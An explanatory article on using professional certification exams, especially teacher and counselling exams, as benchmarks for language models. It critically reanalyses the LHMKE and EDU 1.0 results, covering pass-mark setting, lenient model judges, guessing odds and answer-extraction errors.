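# Professional certification exams as a test of language models' expertise

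## What is a certification exam, and why are language models given them?

People take a certification exam to prove that they have the knowledge expected in an occupation. Teachers, counsellors, nurses, lawyers and accountants all take one on the way into work. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same exams to language models. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on a language model. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Many benchmarks consist of professional exams, and people cite the results as evidence that models have, or lack, professional expertise. The strength of that evidence depends first on what the exams do for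 the people who ordinarily take them.

### Certification and licensing

Licensing and certification exams usually differ in who requires them. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe licensing as permission from a government agency, without which a person may not practise, whatever other training they have. Certification is traditionally voluntary, and a professional body awards it, often for a more advanced level of practice. In American medicine, a state board licenses a doctor to practise medicine in general, and a specialty board may then certify the same doctor as a plastic surgeon.

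Everyday usage is looser than this. American teachers hold a "certificate", but it is mandatory, so Margolis and colleagues treat it as a licence. For simplicity, "certification exam" here covers both kinds, and "licensing exam" means only those that the law requires before a person may practise.

Both kinds of exam exist mainly to protect the public from incompetent practitioners. Examiners design them to decide whether an entrant has the minimum knowledge to practise safely, not to rank those who pass or predict who will do well in the job. The scores might still predict job performance, but that is a separate question. A counsellor who scored 95 on a licensing exam is therefore not necessarily a better counsellor than one who scored 75, and the same caution applies when a language model scores 95.

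Passing an exam is only one of the requirements for a licence. According to the New York State Education Department, a mental health counsellor in New York needs a master's or doctoral degree in counselling and then 3,000 hours of supervised work, at least 1,500 of them in direct contact with clients. Applicants must also be at least 21, be of good moral character and have had training in recognising and reporting child abuse. The exam they must pass is the National Clinical Mental Health Counselor Examination. The department does not accept the National Counselor Examination, a different test from the same board.

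New teachers in New York must meet similar requirements. The state's rules, reproduced on the legal website Justia, require a registered preparation programme, the Educating All Students test and a test in the teacher's own subject. The University at Buffalo's *Certification Requirements for Initial and Initial/Professional Teacher Education Programs* also lists fingerprinting and compulsory workshops. Students at Touro University complete a further assessment during their practicum, the course in which they practise on the job.

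A language model that takes the exam is attempting one of these requirements. Nobody has watched it work with clients for 1,500 hours.

### Question formats

Multiple-choice questions have been the most common format in these exams since the 1960s. In a single-choice question, the candidate picks the one right answer from a list of options. Machines can mark the answers, and a candidate can answer many questions in a day, so examiners can sample a wide field. However, the candidate only has to recognise the right answer, not produce it, and someone who knows nothing will on average get a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing.

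A select-all question has several right options, and markers usually give no credit unless the candidate chooses all of them and no others. With five options there are 31 possible combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time. A candidate who knows four-fifths of the relevant facts can still score nothing. Two exams that cover the same material can therefore produce quite different scores if one relies more on select-all questions, which matters when comparing a model's results across professions.

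Case questions describe a client, patient or situation and ask what is wrong or what to do. A counselling candidate might read about a man who has stopped sleeping and eating since his wife died, then choose between exploring his grief, screening him for suicide risk and referring him to a doctor. All three may be sensible, so the candidate must decide which comes first. Some case questions list options, while others ask for an essay, case discussion or short answer that a marker judges against a scoring guide. Most of New York's subject tests for teachers combine multiple-choice questions with a written assignment, according to Pace University's *New York State Teacher Certification Examinations*, and the foreign language tests add recorded listening or speaking parts.

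Some examiners also interview candidates or watch them work. Margolis and colleagues give the examples of medical students examining an actor who plays a patient, and heart specialists carrying out a procedure on a mannequin in a simulated laboratory. The simulated procedure can show that a candidate can do it under pressure, while a written question shows only that the candidate knows what to do. Text-only benchmarks leave out these interviews and observed tasks.

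### How examiners set the pass mark

The pass mark is the lowest score that the examining body accepts for entry. A round number such as 70% would be arbitrary, because exam papers differ in difficulty. Most licensing and certification bodies instead use some version of the Angoff method, which is based on a 1971 suggestion by the American testing specialist William Angoff.

The Angoff method needs a panel of judges who know the profession. They start by agreeing on a description of an imaginary candidate who is only just competent enough for a licence. Assessment Strategies Inc.'s *The Angoff Method of Standard Setting* (2014) places this candidate "on the borderline" between acceptable and unacceptable performance. Each judge then estimates, for every question, what proportion of borderline candidates would get it right. The sum of a judge's estimates is the score that judge expects a borderline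 candidate to get. The pass mark, as Ricker explains, is the mean of these sums across the judges.

Suppose three judges look at a paper of five questions:

| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
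| Total | 3.65 | 3.20 | 2.75 | 3.2 |

The averages sum to 3.2 out of 5, so the pass mark is 64%. Scores are whole numbers, so a candidate needs four right answers, though this rounding hardly matters on a 200-question exam. Judge A alone would have set the mark at 73% and judge C at 55%.

That spread is a problem because the estimates are hard to make. Judges who qualified long ago may expect too much because they have forgotten how little an entrant knows, while others expect too little because they underrate how intensively candidates prepare. Judges may also have interests of their own. Margolis and colleagues note that established practitioners can gain from a high passing standard that keeps competitors out, while people who run training courses may prefer a low one. They report a recommendation to balance the panel between experienced practitioners, recent entrants and educators.

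The makeup of these panels varies. The American Board of Radiology uses volunteers who already hold its certificate, according to Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams*. Yim, Shin and Huh used 16 nursing professors for a trial on mock versions of the Korean nursing exam, described in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*. A panel usually recommends a passing score to another body. For New York's counsellors, the State Education Department's regulations leave the passing score to the State Board for Mental Health Practitioners.

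The estimates are guesses about people, which matters when a model takes the exam. A borderline human candidate who gets question 5 right has very probably got question 1 right too. A model may recall an obscure statute and then get something wrong that every trainee knows, so a model and a person with the same score may not have the same knowledge.

Exam conditions also affect what a test measures. Margolis and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors answered case questions under a time limit, some with access to an electronic reference work. Access did not change what the test measured, because the doctors had little time to look things up. Margolis and colleagues warn that without a time limit, someone who is not a doctor might pass by searching. A language model has trained on much of what is in such reference works, and it answers in seconds.

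### Three human baselines

A model's exam score means little without a human result to compare it with, and evaluators choose between three. The first is the pass mark, which shows whether the model would have met the minimum for entry. The second is the average candidate's score, which depends on whether the exam is taken by final-year students, people on their third attempt, or both. The third is the score of a specialist who is qualified and working in the profession.

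The specialist will not necessarily score highest of these three on a written exam. Experienced practitioners narrow their work over the years and, as Margolis and colleagues observe, may lose proficiency in areas where they no longer practise. A recent graduate who has just revised the whole syllabus could well outscore them. A model's performance therefore needs to be compared with the average candidate's and the specialist's separately.

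### From exam paper to benchmark

Evaluators like exams because experts have already written and checked the questions, the exams come with an official answer key and a pass mark, and many past papers are public. People who have never heard of a benchmark can also understand a result like "the model passed the nursing exam."

Many examining bodies reuse their questions and guard them closely. Margolis and colleagues describe an American case, decided in 2006, that began when an invigilator caught an employee of a bar-exam coaching company trying to carry questions out on scratch paper. The investigation found about 100 stolen questions. Material a researcher finds online may therefore be an official past paper, a coaching company's imitation or a leaked question. If it was online before the model was trained, the model may have seen it with the answer attached, a problem researchers call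 contamination.

To turn an exam into a benchmark, researchers collect its questions and answer keys, convert scans to text, delete duplicates and match each question to its answer. They often drop questions that need a picture or a recording, and each dropped question makes the benchmark less like the exam for which the judges set the pass mark. They then write a prompt, the text that the model receives, which contains an instruction, the question and its options. Some prompts also include a few solved examples ("few-shot"), while others include none ("zero-shot").

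The model replies in ordinary text, so a small program has to extract the answer, usually by looking for a letter. A reply that covers every option sensibly but never gives a letter as its answer scores zero.

The simplest way to score a model is by its share of right answers. Real exams often have stricter rules, such as a minimum score in every subject regardless of the total. An average over all questions cannot show whether a model would have met those minimums. Written answers need human markers or a model judge, a second language model that marks them against the scoring guide. LHMKE, the 2024 Chinese benchmark on which models did fairly well on teacher exams and poorly on most other professional exams, contains both written and multiple-choice questions.

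### The first 500 jobs

*Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset: The First 500 Jobs for Large Language Models* (Noever and Ciolino, 2023) was an early attempt to test language models on certification exams for hundreds of occupations at once. Noever and Ciolino began by asking how an employer would judge ChatGPT's résumé. They gathered 1,149 exams with 6,137 multiple-choice questions and gave them to two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and the newer GPT-3.5. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in the relevant certification and asked for the letter of the correct answer, without giving any solved examples. The pass mark was 70% on every exam.

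Noever and Ciolino report a pass rate of roughly 39%, but their count of 435 exams at 70% or higher is 38% of the 1,149. The abstract attributes the 39% to GPT-3, but the score sheet in the appendix fits GPT-3.5, which did much better on most of those exams. Noever and Ciolino found the models competent in fields including nursing, pharmacy, counselling and teaching.

About 5,200 of Noever and Ciolino's questions came from roughly 1,100 practice exams on ExamTopics, a website they cite under the title "Actual Exam Material", and readers can't tell from the paper which of these questions ever appeared in a real exam. The other 940 were synthetic questions for 49 further tests, including wine tasting and emotional intelligence. The ExamTopics exams average fewer than five questions each, and many scores are multiples of 25%, as expected with four questions. On a four-question exam with a 70%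 pass mark, a model that gets 60% of such questions right in the long run will pass almost half the time by luck, and one that guesses blindly will pass about one exam in twenty.

The teaching and counselling results show that a pass may mean little. On the Praxis, a series of tests for American teachers, GPT-3.5 scored 75% in mathematics, 50% in reading and 0% in writing, so by the paper's own rule it passed one of the three sections. Noever and Ciolino suspected that an ambiguous prompt caused the zero, which is plausible. GPT-3.5 also scored 75% in counselling, but on the National Counselor Examination, which New York does not accept for a licence. Most of the 1,149 exams are for certificates in the products of Microsoft, Dell, VMware and similar companies. These certificates are more a sign of familiarity with a product than a qualification for a profession.

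In a follow-up the same year, *Evaluating AI Vocational Skills Through Professional Testing*, Noever and Ciolino (2023) gave 100 randomly chosen questions to two groups of people. Around a dozen of their colleagues averaged 73.7, and 25 online workers, each paid two dollars for the whole set, averaged 43.4. Guessing would give about 25. Individual scores ranged from 23 to 92. Almost any model of the time looks like an expert compared with the online workers, but hardly any does compared with the best individual. Neither group represents practising specialists, because the questions came from 1,149 exams in fields as different as nursing and network cabling, and no one practises in all of them.

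## Where does the contrast between teacher exams and other professional exams come from?

The claim that language models do fairly well on teacher exams and badly on most other professional exams comes from *LHMKE*, a benchmark that Liu, Jin and colleagues at Tianjin University released in March 2024. It contains 10,465 questions from Chinese exams in 30 subjects, from primary-school mathematics to professional qualifications.

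Most Chinese benchmarks at the time had only multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues worried that models could use shortcuts to answer these, so about a quarter of their questions need a written answer. College students collected the questions online, as complete exam papers where possible, and each question kept its official marks. A model's result on a 150-mark exam is therefore a score out of 150.

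Eleven Chinese models took the exams, each with 6 to 16 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The prompts contained no solved examples. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the written answers but did not take the exams.

### The marks as percentages

Ten of the 30 subjects are professional exams. Liu and colleagues report raw marks out of maximums that range from 100 to 150, so the table converts the marks to percentages. Baichuan2-13B-Chat had the highest total across the ten exams.

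| Exam | Full marks | Baichuan2-13B-Chat | InternLM-Chat-7B | Mean of 11 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher certification | 150 | 73.9% | 35.8% | 50.7% |
| Civil service | 100 | 39.2% | 42.9% | 32.3% |
| Construction practice | 120 | 50.0% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| Safety engineer | 100 | 38.0% | 35.5% | 26.4% |
| Psychological counsellor | 100 | 7.4% | 47.5% | 22.8% |
| Public accountant | 100 | 29.3% | 20.5% | 22.1% |
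| Fire engineer | 120 | 26.4% | 26.1% | 19.4% |
| Cost economist | 100 | 27.3% | 28.8% | 19.4% |
| Economist | 140 | 28.4% | 31.9% | 18.8% |
| Tax practitioner | 140 | 20.6% | 26.1% | 14.7% |

Ten of the 11 models got their best result on the teacher exam, and the mean on the other nine exams was about 23%. The models averaged 54% on the school subjects, so their 51% average on the teacher exam looks much more like a school result than a professional one. Liu and colleagues likewise argued that models score well on a professional exam when its content is close to what schools teach, and struggle with specialised professional knowledge.

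Liu and colleagues were particularly struck by Baichuan2-13B-Chat's score of 7.4 out of 100 in counselling. The same model scored 158.9 out of 300 (53%) on university psychology, the highest of any model tested. They concluded that models had acquired a great deal of knowledge but that "a significant gap" still separated them from domain experts.

But no domain expert took any of the exams. The only human judgements Liu and colleagues report come from three postgraduate students, who marked a sample of the models' answers. Liu and colleagues also did not compare the scores with the official pass marks. The gap they describe is between a model's score and full marks, which working accountants and counsellors would not reach either.

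### What is in the teacher exam

Liu and colleagues label their teacher exam "General Qualifications". China's national standard for teacher exams, the Ministry of Education's *中小学和幼儿园教师资格考试标准（试行）* (2011), sets three aims. Candidates should have sound ideas about education, a grasp of law and professional ethics, and basic abilities such as reading, expression and logical reasoning. They should know the principles of teaching, student guidance and class management. They should also be able to teach their own subject, including planning lessons and assessing pupils.

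The exam in LHMKE appears to cover mainly general abilities, law and ethics. It is worth 150 marks, and its sample essay task has nearly the same wording as the one in the secondary-school paper "Comprehensive Quality" (综合素质). *《综合素质》考试大纲*, an outline of an exam with that name, gives 48% of the marks to reading, reasoning, handling information and writing, and 13% each to ideas about education, education law, professional ethics and general culture.

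Little of this is specific to teaching, as past papers show. A test-preparation site hosts several under the title *2017 上半年教师资格证考试《中学综合素质》真题* (2020). The paper from the first half of 2017 opens with 29 single-choice questions worth two marks each. Sixteen are about schools. In one, a teacher makes pupils finish their homework before they may enter the classroom, and the candidate must say whether this is legal. The other 13 cover topics such as Bach's nationality, the author of a famous Tang poem and what Excel's filter function does to the rows it leaves out.

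Three longer questions follow, worth 14 marks each. Two ask the candidate to evaluate a teacher's conduct, and one tests comprehension of an essay about literature. The last task is a 50-mark essay of at least 1,000 characters on an actor's remark that people climbing a mountain should never look down on those coming down. In total, 90 of the 150 marks (60%) have nothing to do with schools or teaching, so a well-read person who had never thought about education could earn them.

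Liu and colleagues were right that the exam is close to school material. But a high score is weak evidence of expertise in teaching, because most of the marks are for general literacy. The exam hardly tests pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowing how to make a particular subject understandable to particular learners.

The teacher exam's closeness to school material also doesn't explain some of the differences between models. InternLM-Chat-7B and Baichuan2-7B-Chat scored about the same on the school subjects (65% and 63%), but 36% and 72% on the teacher exam. If knowledge of school material determined teacher exam scores, the two models should have scored closer together.

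The written answers are the more likely cause. Most of the 11 models did better on written questions than on multiple-choice ones, and the Baichuan2 models did best on the written questions. The exceptions were the two InternLM models, which were the strongest on multiple choice but did worse on written questions. In the 2017 exam paper, only four of the 33 questions are written, but they carry 92 of the 150 marks.

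Only 322 of the 3,356 questions in LHMKE's ten professional exams require written answers. Liu and colleagues report this split only for the ten exams combined, so the share of marks for writing in the other nine is unclear. It would have to be unusually large to match the teacher exam's 61%.

### A lenient judge

The weight on writing matters because GPT-4 graded generously. It scored each answer out of 10 by comparing it with a reference answer, which the prompt described as completely correct. An answer that matched the reference's main points and had no errors of detail got 10. A partial match got 0 to 5, an answer that left out important points got 0 to 3, and an irrelevant answer or one with a clear factual error got 0. The rules did not cover scores between 5 and 10.

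These rules suit a short factual answer much better than an essay. Liu and colleagues give an example from the teacher exam that requires an essay of at least 1,000 characters on an old saying that winter, night and rainy days are spare time. The reference answer is three sentences long: time is precious, people who value it tend to achieve something, and valuing it shows respect for life, work and other people. Nearly any fluent essay on the value of time would match those points.

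To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had the three postgraduates mark 100 randomly chosen written answers too. The postgraduates gave an average of 2.76 out of 10, while GPT-4 gave 5.0, or 6.83 without the scoring rules in its prompt. The correlation between GPT-4's marks and the postgraduates' was about 0.7, so it mostly agreed with them about which answers were better. That is good enough for ranking models, and GPT-4 was the best single judge that Liu and colleagues tried. GPT-3.5 gave an average of 5.92, and its correlation with the postgraduates was only about 0.35. A second GPT-4 that reviewed the first one's marks changed almost nothing.

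The students' marking was not perfect either. All three gave zero to the same 22 answers, but they agreed on a full 10 only once, and their marks differed widely on about a fifth of the answers. Still, only a very large error in their marking would close the gap between 2.76 and 5.0.

A rough correction is to multiply the written marks by 2.76/5.0, or about 0.55. Liu and colleagues do not split the teacher score into its parts, but the format of the 2017 exam paper limits the possible splits. If Baichuan2-13B-Chat got all 58 single-choice marks, the other 52.8 of its 110.8 marks came from writing. These shrink to about 29, for a total of 87 out of 150 (58%). If it instead got full marks for writing, only 18.8 marks came from single-choice questions, and the corrected total is about 70 (46%). The corrected score is therefore between 46% and 58%, down from 74%.

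The average model's corrected teacher score depends on how many single-choice questions it got right. The score falls from 51% to about 37% if the model got half of them right, to 32% if it got a quarter, and to 41% if it got three quarters. The correction assumes that GPT-4 graded teacher essays as leniently as the 100 sampled answers, which came from the whole benchmark. It may have graded the essays more leniently, given the three-sentence reference answer.

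### The odds of guessing

The marking of multiple-choice questions had the opposite effect, lowering scores on many of the other exams. A select-all question with four options, at least two of them correct, has 11 possible answers (six pairs, four sets of three and one set of four). A guesser who knows that several options are correct has a one in 11 chance (9%) of getting it right, compared with one in four on a single-choice question.

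Liu and colleagues reproduce a select-all question from the counselling exam. The candidate has to classify the thinking behind the statement that other people must treat me the way I treat them. The options are the golden rule, an absolute demand, overgeneralisation and the reverse golden rule. The correct answer is both the absolute demand and the reverse golden rule, so a model that selects only one gets no credit.

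The length of the official answers gives an idea of how common select-all questions are. Multiple-choice answers in the school subjects average 1.0 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), which fits a single letter every time, while those in the professional exams average 1.4. If each letter is one token and select-all answers have two or three letters, then between 20% and 40% of the professional multiple-choice questions are select-all.

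Blind guessing on that mix would get 19% to 22% of the questions right, and a smaller share of the marks where select-all questions count double. The average model scored 22% in accountancy, 19% on the fire engineer exam and 15% in tax. These scores are close to chance, so the exams detected almost no knowledge in the models and can't show how far the models were from the level of an accountant or an engineer.

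Some real exams give partial credit for incomplete answers. China's exam for auditors is not among the ten, but it is closely related to the accountancy exam. According to *《审计理论与实务》各题型答题方法、评分扣分标准* (2024), a test-preparation company's guide to its marking, its select-all questions are worth two marks and have five options. A candidate who picks only some of the right options, and no wrong ones, gets half a mark for each. Liu and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions by accuracy, which normally means all or nothing, so a model that picked only one of several right options would probably get nothing in LHMKE, compared with half a mark on the auditors' exam.

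### Scores that are too low for guessing

Some of the counselling scores are lower than blind guessing would produce. Chinese-Alpaca-2-7B scored 0.6 out of 100 and Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B scored 1.8. Every professional exam in LHMKE has at least 270 questions, so 0.6 corresponds to about two right answers if the questions carry equal marks. Even if every question were select-all, blind guessing would get about 25 right.

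A model that always replied with a single letter would fail every select-all question but get a quarter of the single-choice questions right by luck. It would score as low as 0.6 only if the single-choice questions carried less than 3% of the marks. More likely, the scoring program could not find an answer letter in many of the replies. Liu and colleagues do not describe how they extracted the letters. Chinese-Alpaca-2-13B also got 3 marks out of 300 in Chinese medicine. Even a model that has never seen a medical text should score at the level of chance, so the unbalanced training data that Liu and colleagues suggested as a possible cause does not seem to explain this result.

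In a similar study from the same period, weak models did score about as well as random guessing. Koto, Aisyah and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Only Pass Primary School Exams in Indonesia*, gave 24 models nearly 15,000 Indonesian school questions, on which random guessing gets 20% to 27% depending on the subject area. The worst model averaged 22%. For the open models, they took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, so every question got an answer. For GPT-3.5, they looked for a letter at the start of the reply and picked an option at random if they found none. They also tried two ways of extracting answers from the same open model and got different accuracies.

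Baichuan2-13B-Chat's 7.4% in counselling is also suspect, because it too is below one in 11 and doesn't fit the model's other results. The two Baichuan2 models came first and second in university psychology but scored only 7% and 16% in counselling. Among the other models, the four that did best in psychology also did best in counselling, where they scored 30% to 47.5%. A quirk in how the Baichuan2 models phrased their answers would explain this more simply than a skill that counsellors need and psychology students lack, since it would be odd for such a gap to hurt only one family of models.

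The result that Liu and colleagues found most informative about domain expertise may therefore be largely due to format. *CPsyExam* (2024), a later benchmark that draws on both the counsellor and the teacher exams, reports separate scores for each format, which should help to settle this.

### How much of the contrast is left

Two corrections remove most of the gap between teaching and counselling. The original means are 51% and 23%, 28 points apart. Leaving out the three counselling scores that are too low even for guessing raises the counselling mean to 30%, and marking the teachers' essays as strictly as the postgraduates did lowers the teaching mean to about 37%. The remaining gap of roughly seven points is well within the error of such a crude calculation. This makes it less odd that InternLM-Chat-7B scored higher in counselling than in teaching even before any correction.

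The contrast with tax, accountancy and engineering is better supported. A gap of around 14 points remains between the corrected teaching score and the 23% average on the other nine exams. The true gap might be somewhat larger, because some of those nine, including the construction exam, also contain written answers that GPT-4 marked too generously.

Some of those 14 points still come from the format. A model that guessed every single-choice question on the teacher paper and received the postgraduates' average of 2.76 out of 10 for its written answers would score 27% without knowing anything about schools. About 14 of its marks would come from guessing and 25 from writing. It would get around 20% on a paper with the mix of single-choice and select-all questions described above.

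The size of the contrast also varies a lot between models. InternLM-Chat-7B-v1.1, an updated version of InternLM-Chat-7B, scored 46% in teaching and 43% in each of accountancy, counselling and the civil service exam. It scored 28% in tax and 22% on the fire engineer exam, which is more in line with the other models. Nearly all 11 models fit a narrower pattern than the one Liu and colleagues described. Small Chinese models of 2023 could read and write well enough to earn marks on a test of general literacy, but they knew very little about tax law or fire safety.

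## How do current models score on teacher exams, and what do they still get wrong?

The 11 models in LHMKE averaged 51% on a Chinese teacher exam that tested mainly general literacy. Newer models score above 90% on a much broader set of teacher exams. The broadest test is EDU 1.0 (September 2026). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models*, gave 10,012 questions from three countries to 36 model configurations. A model that can use extended reasoning, which means working through a problem at length before answering, counts as two configurations, one with reasoning on and one with it off.

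### Exams from three countries

The American questions come from the Praxis series, which tests basic academic skills, the principles of teaching and the candidate's own subject. The Chinese questions cover the whole national exam for secondary-school teachers, which includes a general paper called "Comprehensive Quality" (the one LHMKE seems to have used), a paper on education and classroom management, a paper on teaching the candidate's subject, and an interview.

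The Indian questions come from the recruitment exams of Kendriya Vidyalaya Sangathan (KVS), which runs government schools. Each paper is for a particular post, such as chemistry teacher or guidance counsellor. These exams select people for jobs, so they are not strictly certification exams, but candidates take them at a similar point in their careers.

Nearly nine in ten of the questions are multiple choice, but a few written tasks can carry more than half the marks on a Chinese exam, so a plain average over all questions would give writing too little weight. Li and colleagues also calculate a "response-balanced" score, in which each country counts for a third. Within the American and Chinese portions, multiple-choice questions and written answers count equally.

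| Country | Multiple-choice questions | Weight | Written answers | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 1,786 | 1/6 | 117 | 1/6 |
| China | 3,660 | 1/6 | 1,028 | 1/6 |
| India | 3,421 | 1/3 | none | none |

Interviews and teaching demonstrations count as written answers here. The drawback of this weighting is that 117 American answers make up a sixth of the total score, so each counts as much as 31 Chinese multiple-choice questions.

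On the multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues gave no credit for replies without a readable answer letter or for partly right answers to select-all questions.

### The scores

The table shows the best model overall, the best open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its parameters so that others can run it), the best model that runs on a single specialised chip, and some others for comparison.

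| Model | US | China | India | Balanced score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.7% | 95.2% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 96.2–96.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B (best open-weight) | 95.1% | 94.7% | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.0–94.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.6% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 92.9–93.8 |
| Qwen3.6 27B (best on one chip) | 95.7% | 92.9% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 91.7–92.6 |
| GPT 5.2 | 86.1% | 88.1% | 80.2% | 87.2% | 86.6–87.8 |
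| Phi-3.5 Vision (lowest) | 61.9% | 44.5% | 57.1% | 54.7% | 53.9–55.6 |

The interval shows how much a score might have changed if the exams had contained different questions of the same kind. Li and colleagues estimated it by drawing 10,000 new sets of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score for each set. The interval covers the middle 95% of these scores. Gemini's interval lies well above Qwen3.5 397B's, so chance in the choice of questions does not explain Gemini's lead. The intervals do not account for marking mistakes or the possibility that a model had already seen the questions.

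It is puzzling that GPT 5.2 scored slightly lower than Qwen3.5 9B (87.9%), a far smaller model. GPT 5.2's scores in the three countries are close to those of Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning switched off (87%, 92% and 78%), so it may have answered with little or no reasoning. I would not treat its score as a measure of what OpenAI's models know about teaching.

The ranking of models hardly depends on the country. The rank correlation between any two of the three exams is at least 0.91, even though the exams differ in language, curriculum and format. This suggests that the exams mostly measure general ability.

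### Who marked the written answers

Li and colleagues had two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 397B, mark each written answer against a scoring guide, and averaged the two marks. They chose open-weight models so that other researchers could repeat the marking. A table caption in their paper mentions three judges rather than two.

Three education experts independently marked 500 of the answers to check the judges. The experts agreed closely with each other, scoring 0.898 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rank correlation between the judges' marks and the experts' was 0.864. Agreement between the judges and the experts was 0.783 on a stricter measure that also penalises marking that is consistently too generous or too harsh. GPT-4 would probably have done much worse on that measure in LHMKE, where its marks were nearly twice as high as the postgraduates'.

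The judges may still grade written answers too leniently. Gemma 4 E2B, a very small model from Google, averages 61.2% across the three countries but has a balanced score of 66.2%, which differs only in the weight given to written answers. This gap implies that its written answers scored about 20 points above its multiple-choice ones, assuming the same difference in the two countries that use both formats. The same calculation gives about ten points for GPT 5.2 and almost nothing for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li and colleagues suspect that judges with a scoring guide tend to reward well-formed answers, which a small model can produce, though small models might also be better at writing about teaching than at choosing between options.

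Both judges are also models in the ranking. Qwen3.5 397B awarded half of its own written marks, and that half makes up a sixth of its balanced score. If it scored its own answers five points out of 100 too high, its total would rise by about 0.8. That is too little to matter for the gap to Gemini, but it could account for most of Qwen's one-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6.

### Pedagogical content knowledge

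Li and colleagues conclude that models still lack pedagogical content knowledge, a term the education researcher Lee Shulman introduced in 1986.

A teacher with pedagogical content knowledge of fractions knows that many pupils will add a half and a third by adding the tops and the bottoms to get two fifths, why this seems sensible to them, and which drawing will make them doubt it. This differs from subject knowledge, such as being able to add the fractions correctly, and from general teaching knowledge, such as giving pupils time to think before calling on one of them.

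A question from a Chilean teacher exam shows how examiners test this. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, reproduce it in English. A preschool team wants to check whether children can communicate basic properties of natural things they explore, such as colour, texture or size. The candidate must choose the behaviour that shows this:

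- Santiago draws stones of different sizes.
- Pablo sees his reflection in a spoon and says "Look, Pablo!"
- Maria collects different kinds of leaves in a basket.
- Soledad rubs some seeds in her hands and says "Prickly".

The answer is Soledad, because she describes a texture in words. Maria may have noticed differences between the leaves, but she hasn't communicated any. Pablo is talking, but about a spoon. Santiago is the tempting wrong answer, because size is one of the listed properties and a drawing can communicate something.

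The question is about science for very young children, and knowing more botany would not help. A careful reader who has never worked in a preschool could answer it by comparing each option with the wording of the objective. A multiple-choice question cannot test the preschool teacher's harder task of thinking of an activity that gets a quiet child to say "prickly".

Models do much worse when they have to do the teaching themselves. On TutorBench, a tutoring test run by Scale Labs, they average only 37.4% when they have to offer alternative solutions, examples and analogies. Kimi K2.5 scores 54.6% overall on TutorBench and 93.0% on EDU 1.0. The two tests are scored differently, so the size of the gap means little, but models clearly have far more room to improve at tutoring.

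### Where the best models lose points

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 397B and Qwen3.6 27B all score above 95% on basic literacy and on general teaching principles, but each does worse in at least one subject area. The two Qwen models score 89.9% and 88.7% in language arts. Gemini's weakest subject area, at 92.9%, is "education practice and student development". This category covers school counselling, art, health and physical education, so the score doesn't show whether counselling questions are the problem. On the Chinese teaching demonstration, all three models score between 88.5% and 88.9%, lower than Gemini scores in any subject area.

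A low score on a subject paper may not mean weak pedagogical content knowledge, because these papers also test knowledge of the subject itself. Qwen3.6 27B got 100% in Praxis mathematics and 94.9% in Praxis language arts, the best result of the three models in both. It got only 82.0% in Indian language arts, which covers English and Hindi, while the best score there was 98.8%. It seems more likely that the model knows too little Hindi or too little about the Indian syllabus than that it is worse at explaining language to Indian students.

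Extended reasoning helps most with mathematics. Li and colleagues compared one model with and without it in 20 areas. Reasoning raised the score in 18 of them, including by 26.1 points in Praxis mathematics. The two exceptions both tested pedagogical judgement. With reasoning, the model wrote thousands more characters but scored 2.1 points lower on the Chinese exam paper on teaching principles and 1.7 points lower on the structured interview. A model can check each step of a mathematics problem, but there is usually no such check for the best way to respond to a pupil.

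Li and colleagues name the model as Qwen3.6 35B, but they may have meant Qwen3.5 35B. In their results table, Qwen3.6 35B has the same balanced score with and without reasoning (86.4%), and its Indian score is slightly lower with reasoning, which is impossible if every Indian area improved. Qwen3.5 35B rose from 86.2% to 91.4%, which fits the description much better. The general pattern does not depend on this comparison. Across several sizes of Qwen3.5, reasoning changed the score on teaching principles by at most 1.3 points in either direction, but added 4.0 to 7.9 points on the subject papers.

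**Errors.** Expert annotators sorted 150 wrong multiple-choice answers from each of the three leading models into eight categories by main cause. Four categories are unrelated to teaching: missing basic knowledge, missing subject knowledge, misperceiving the material, and faulty reasoning about the context. The other four are misjudgments about the learner, general pedagogy, the education system, and how to teach the particular subject.

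The four pedagogy-related categories account for 17.3% of Qwen3.6 27B's errors and 52.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Over all questions, Qwen loses about 8.6 marks in every 100 and Gemini about 3.7. If the error shares hold for all lost marks, Qwen loses about 1.5 marks to pedagogy and Gemini about 1.9, which is no real difference with samples of this size. Errors outside pedagogy account for the remaining 7.1 marks for Qwen and 1.8 for Gemini. On this estimate, Gemini scores higher because it makes fewer errors outside pedagogy.

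This supports part of Li and colleagues' conclusion. Mistakes about teaching persist as models improve, but only one of the four categories is about teaching a particular subject, so 52% is an upper limit on the share of mistakes that involve pedagogical content knowledge. Missing subject knowledge is still the largest single category for all three models, at between 32% and 40%. Li and colleagues also say that pedagogical content knowledge is not a by-product of scale or longer reasoning, yet in their own analysis scores on the subject papers improve with both, while scores on general teaching principles do not.

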